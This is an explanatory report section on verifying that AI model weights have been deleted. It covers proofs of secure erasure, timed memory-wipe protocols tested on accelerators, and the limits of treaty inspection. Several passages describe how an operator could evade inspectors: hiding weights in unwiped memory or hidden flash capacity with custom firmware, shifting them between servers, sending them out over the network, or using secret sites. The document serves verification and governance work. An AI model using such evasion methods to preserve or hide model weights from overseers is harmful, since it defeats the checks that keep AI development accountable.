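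Staff should get written clearance from the company's lawyers before shredding each batch of drives. Often they can copy the files relevant to a legal dispute to a protected system, record a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file), and destroy the drive once the lawyers agree that the copy is sufficient. If the dispute is about what someone deleted, a copy of the remaining files may not be enough, and staff have to keep the drive. The inventory should mark it as held and name the case, so that no one mistakes it for a drive that someone forgot to destroy.

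### How a computer can prove that it has erased its memory

An inspector from a rival government might not trust the company that made the destruction records, and might also want to check that data has been erased from a cluster that will stay in use. Computer scientists have worked on a method for this called a proof of secure erasure.

Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), developed it for small devices that might contain malicious software. The simplest version has two steps:

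1. The inspector's computer sends as many random bits as the device's memory can hold.
2. The device sends the same bits back.

Random data can't be compressed, so if a device with *n* bits of memory correctly returns all *n* random bits, it has no room left for anything else, whatever software it was running before.

Sending all the random data back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik had the device return a short checksum instead. The checksum depends on a secret key, which they placed in the last bits of the data, so the device must store everything it receives before it can start the calculation. With an ordinary hash, the device could do the calculation as the bits arrived and discard them. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, the transmission took about 59 seconds and the checksum took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the algorithm.

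The inspector can save more time by checking only some blocks. If a device has kept old data in a fraction *f* of its memory, the chance that *t* random checks all miss it is

(1 − *f*)^*t*

With 1% of the memory unerased and 512 checks, this is about 0.6%. (Perito and Tsudik give 0.06%, apparently a slip.)

The proof assumes that the inspector knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. A device connected to a second computer could send the random bits there and keep its old data.

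*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) uses time limits to prevent a device from relying on outside help. After the device fills its memory, the inspector asks for randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and accepts only answers that arrive within a strict limit, which is too short for a distant helper to reply. In two of the paper's protocols, the inspector sends a short seed instead of all the random data, and the device uses the seed to compute a long chain of values, each of which depends on earlier ones. A device that discards a value to save space would take too long to recompute it.

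*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three cheap microcontrollers, erasing 2 to 8 KB. No protocol was best in every setting. The fastest on one chip took 1.3 seconds for 8 KB, but it guarantees erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. Three of the protocols are designed to work even if a distant helper assists the device. With 71 timed questions, these three could show that at least 90% of the memory had been erased, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheating device would pass. Showing that 99% had been erased would take hundreds of questions.

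If erasure is unproven for 10% of a device's storage, that matters little on a chip with 8 KB. On a server with 15 TB of flash, the unproven portion would be 1.5 TB, enough to hold three copies of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter.

### Trying it on AI hardware

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes early experiments with this method on NVIDIA H200 accelerators. The design lets the device compute its own filler data, as Bursuc and colleagues proposed. The processor in the test could calculate about 40.9 million values a second, so with a time limit of one millisecond a cheater could recompute

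40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900 values

before the answer was due. Amodo Design therefore arranged the data so that restoring any missing value takes at least 65,536 calculations.

From these tests, the company estimated that wiping a GB200 compute tray, a newer NVIDIA server unit, would take 43 minutes if the inspector ignored its disks. With 15 TB of storage included, it could take more than 24 hours because the drives are slow. A solid-state drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second slowed after about 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB per second over a full terabyte.

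Writing to all the drives at once would save time. If each of the eight drives in an example server held 1.92 TB and wrote at that speed, filling them together would take a little over three hours. Amodo Design has not yet tested this, and newer drives may be faster.

The inspector also has to test all the servers at the same time. If they wiped one at a time, the operator could move the weights to a server that had already passed. For the example cluster, that means stopping 12,500 servers for several hours, which is expensive but far cheaper than destroying their drives.

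A model's large size makes it easier for an inspector to find. If an operator hides a 500 GB model on one server with 15 TB of flash, the model fills about 3% of the space, and the chance that 200 random checks all miss it is about 0.1%. Spreading the model over 500 servers, with 1 GB on each, doesn't improve the operator's odds if the inspector makes 200 checks on every server, because the total number of checks also rises 500-fold.

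The operator gains more by using memory that the test can't reach. Amodo Design expects to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, mainly for the operating system and drivers. 1 GiB on each of 12,500 servers adds up to about 13 TB, enough for 26 copies of the model. Turning off the power would clear any of this memory that is volatile. The spare capacity inside flash drives is harder to deal with. If 12% of the flash is hidden from the computer, as in NIST's example drive, a server with 15 TB of usable storage has about 2 TB more that the inspector can't check. Ordinary firmware would not let anyone store a model there, but a state could write its own firmware.

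### What an inspector could conclude

A successful test would show that the tested memory held almost nothing except the filler data at that moment, but not that the old weights are beyond laboratory recovery. Bursuc et al. and Gil-Pons et al. both distinguish their protocols from permanent data destruction for this reason. A drive that passes may still have stale blocks that a specialist could read from the chips.

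When hardware is being retired, an inspector can simply watch staff shred the drives and wait an hour with the power off. Proofs of erasure are more useful when a cluster has to keep running, for example if two countries agreed to delete a dangerous model but keep their data centers.

Neither method can show that no other copy exists. An operator could remove a few drives before the inspector arrived, which is a reason to count and seal all the drives well in advance. The operator could also send the weights to another site over the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second risk by proposing devices that record a hash of everything entering or leaving a data center by wire. An inspector could later demand the original data behind any hash and have it checked in a secure facility. The system would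 have to be in place before the weights exist, because it can't reveal earlier transfers, and it would not detect a drive being carried out of the building.

Secret data centers are a problem for any attempt to apply these practices to AI clusters. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking AI treaties, objected that it fails if a government can build sites that inspectors don't know about. The author agreed that the problem was very important but left it out of scope because the likely solutions are political. Physical security is also hard to check. Model weights are easier to smuggle out than a rack of accelerators because they fit on one pocket-sized drive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors may easily confirm that a data center can prevent chip theft, but that protecting weights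 takes a much higher level of security, which is harder to verify.

An agreement to delete a model would also have to cover preserved copies. A company that keeps its old weights could declare the archive and let inspectors seal and count the tapes, much as a weapons laboratory accounts for its classified disks. If the agreement allowed no copies, the company would have to break its preservation commitment, and inspectors would still have only its word that no other copies remained.
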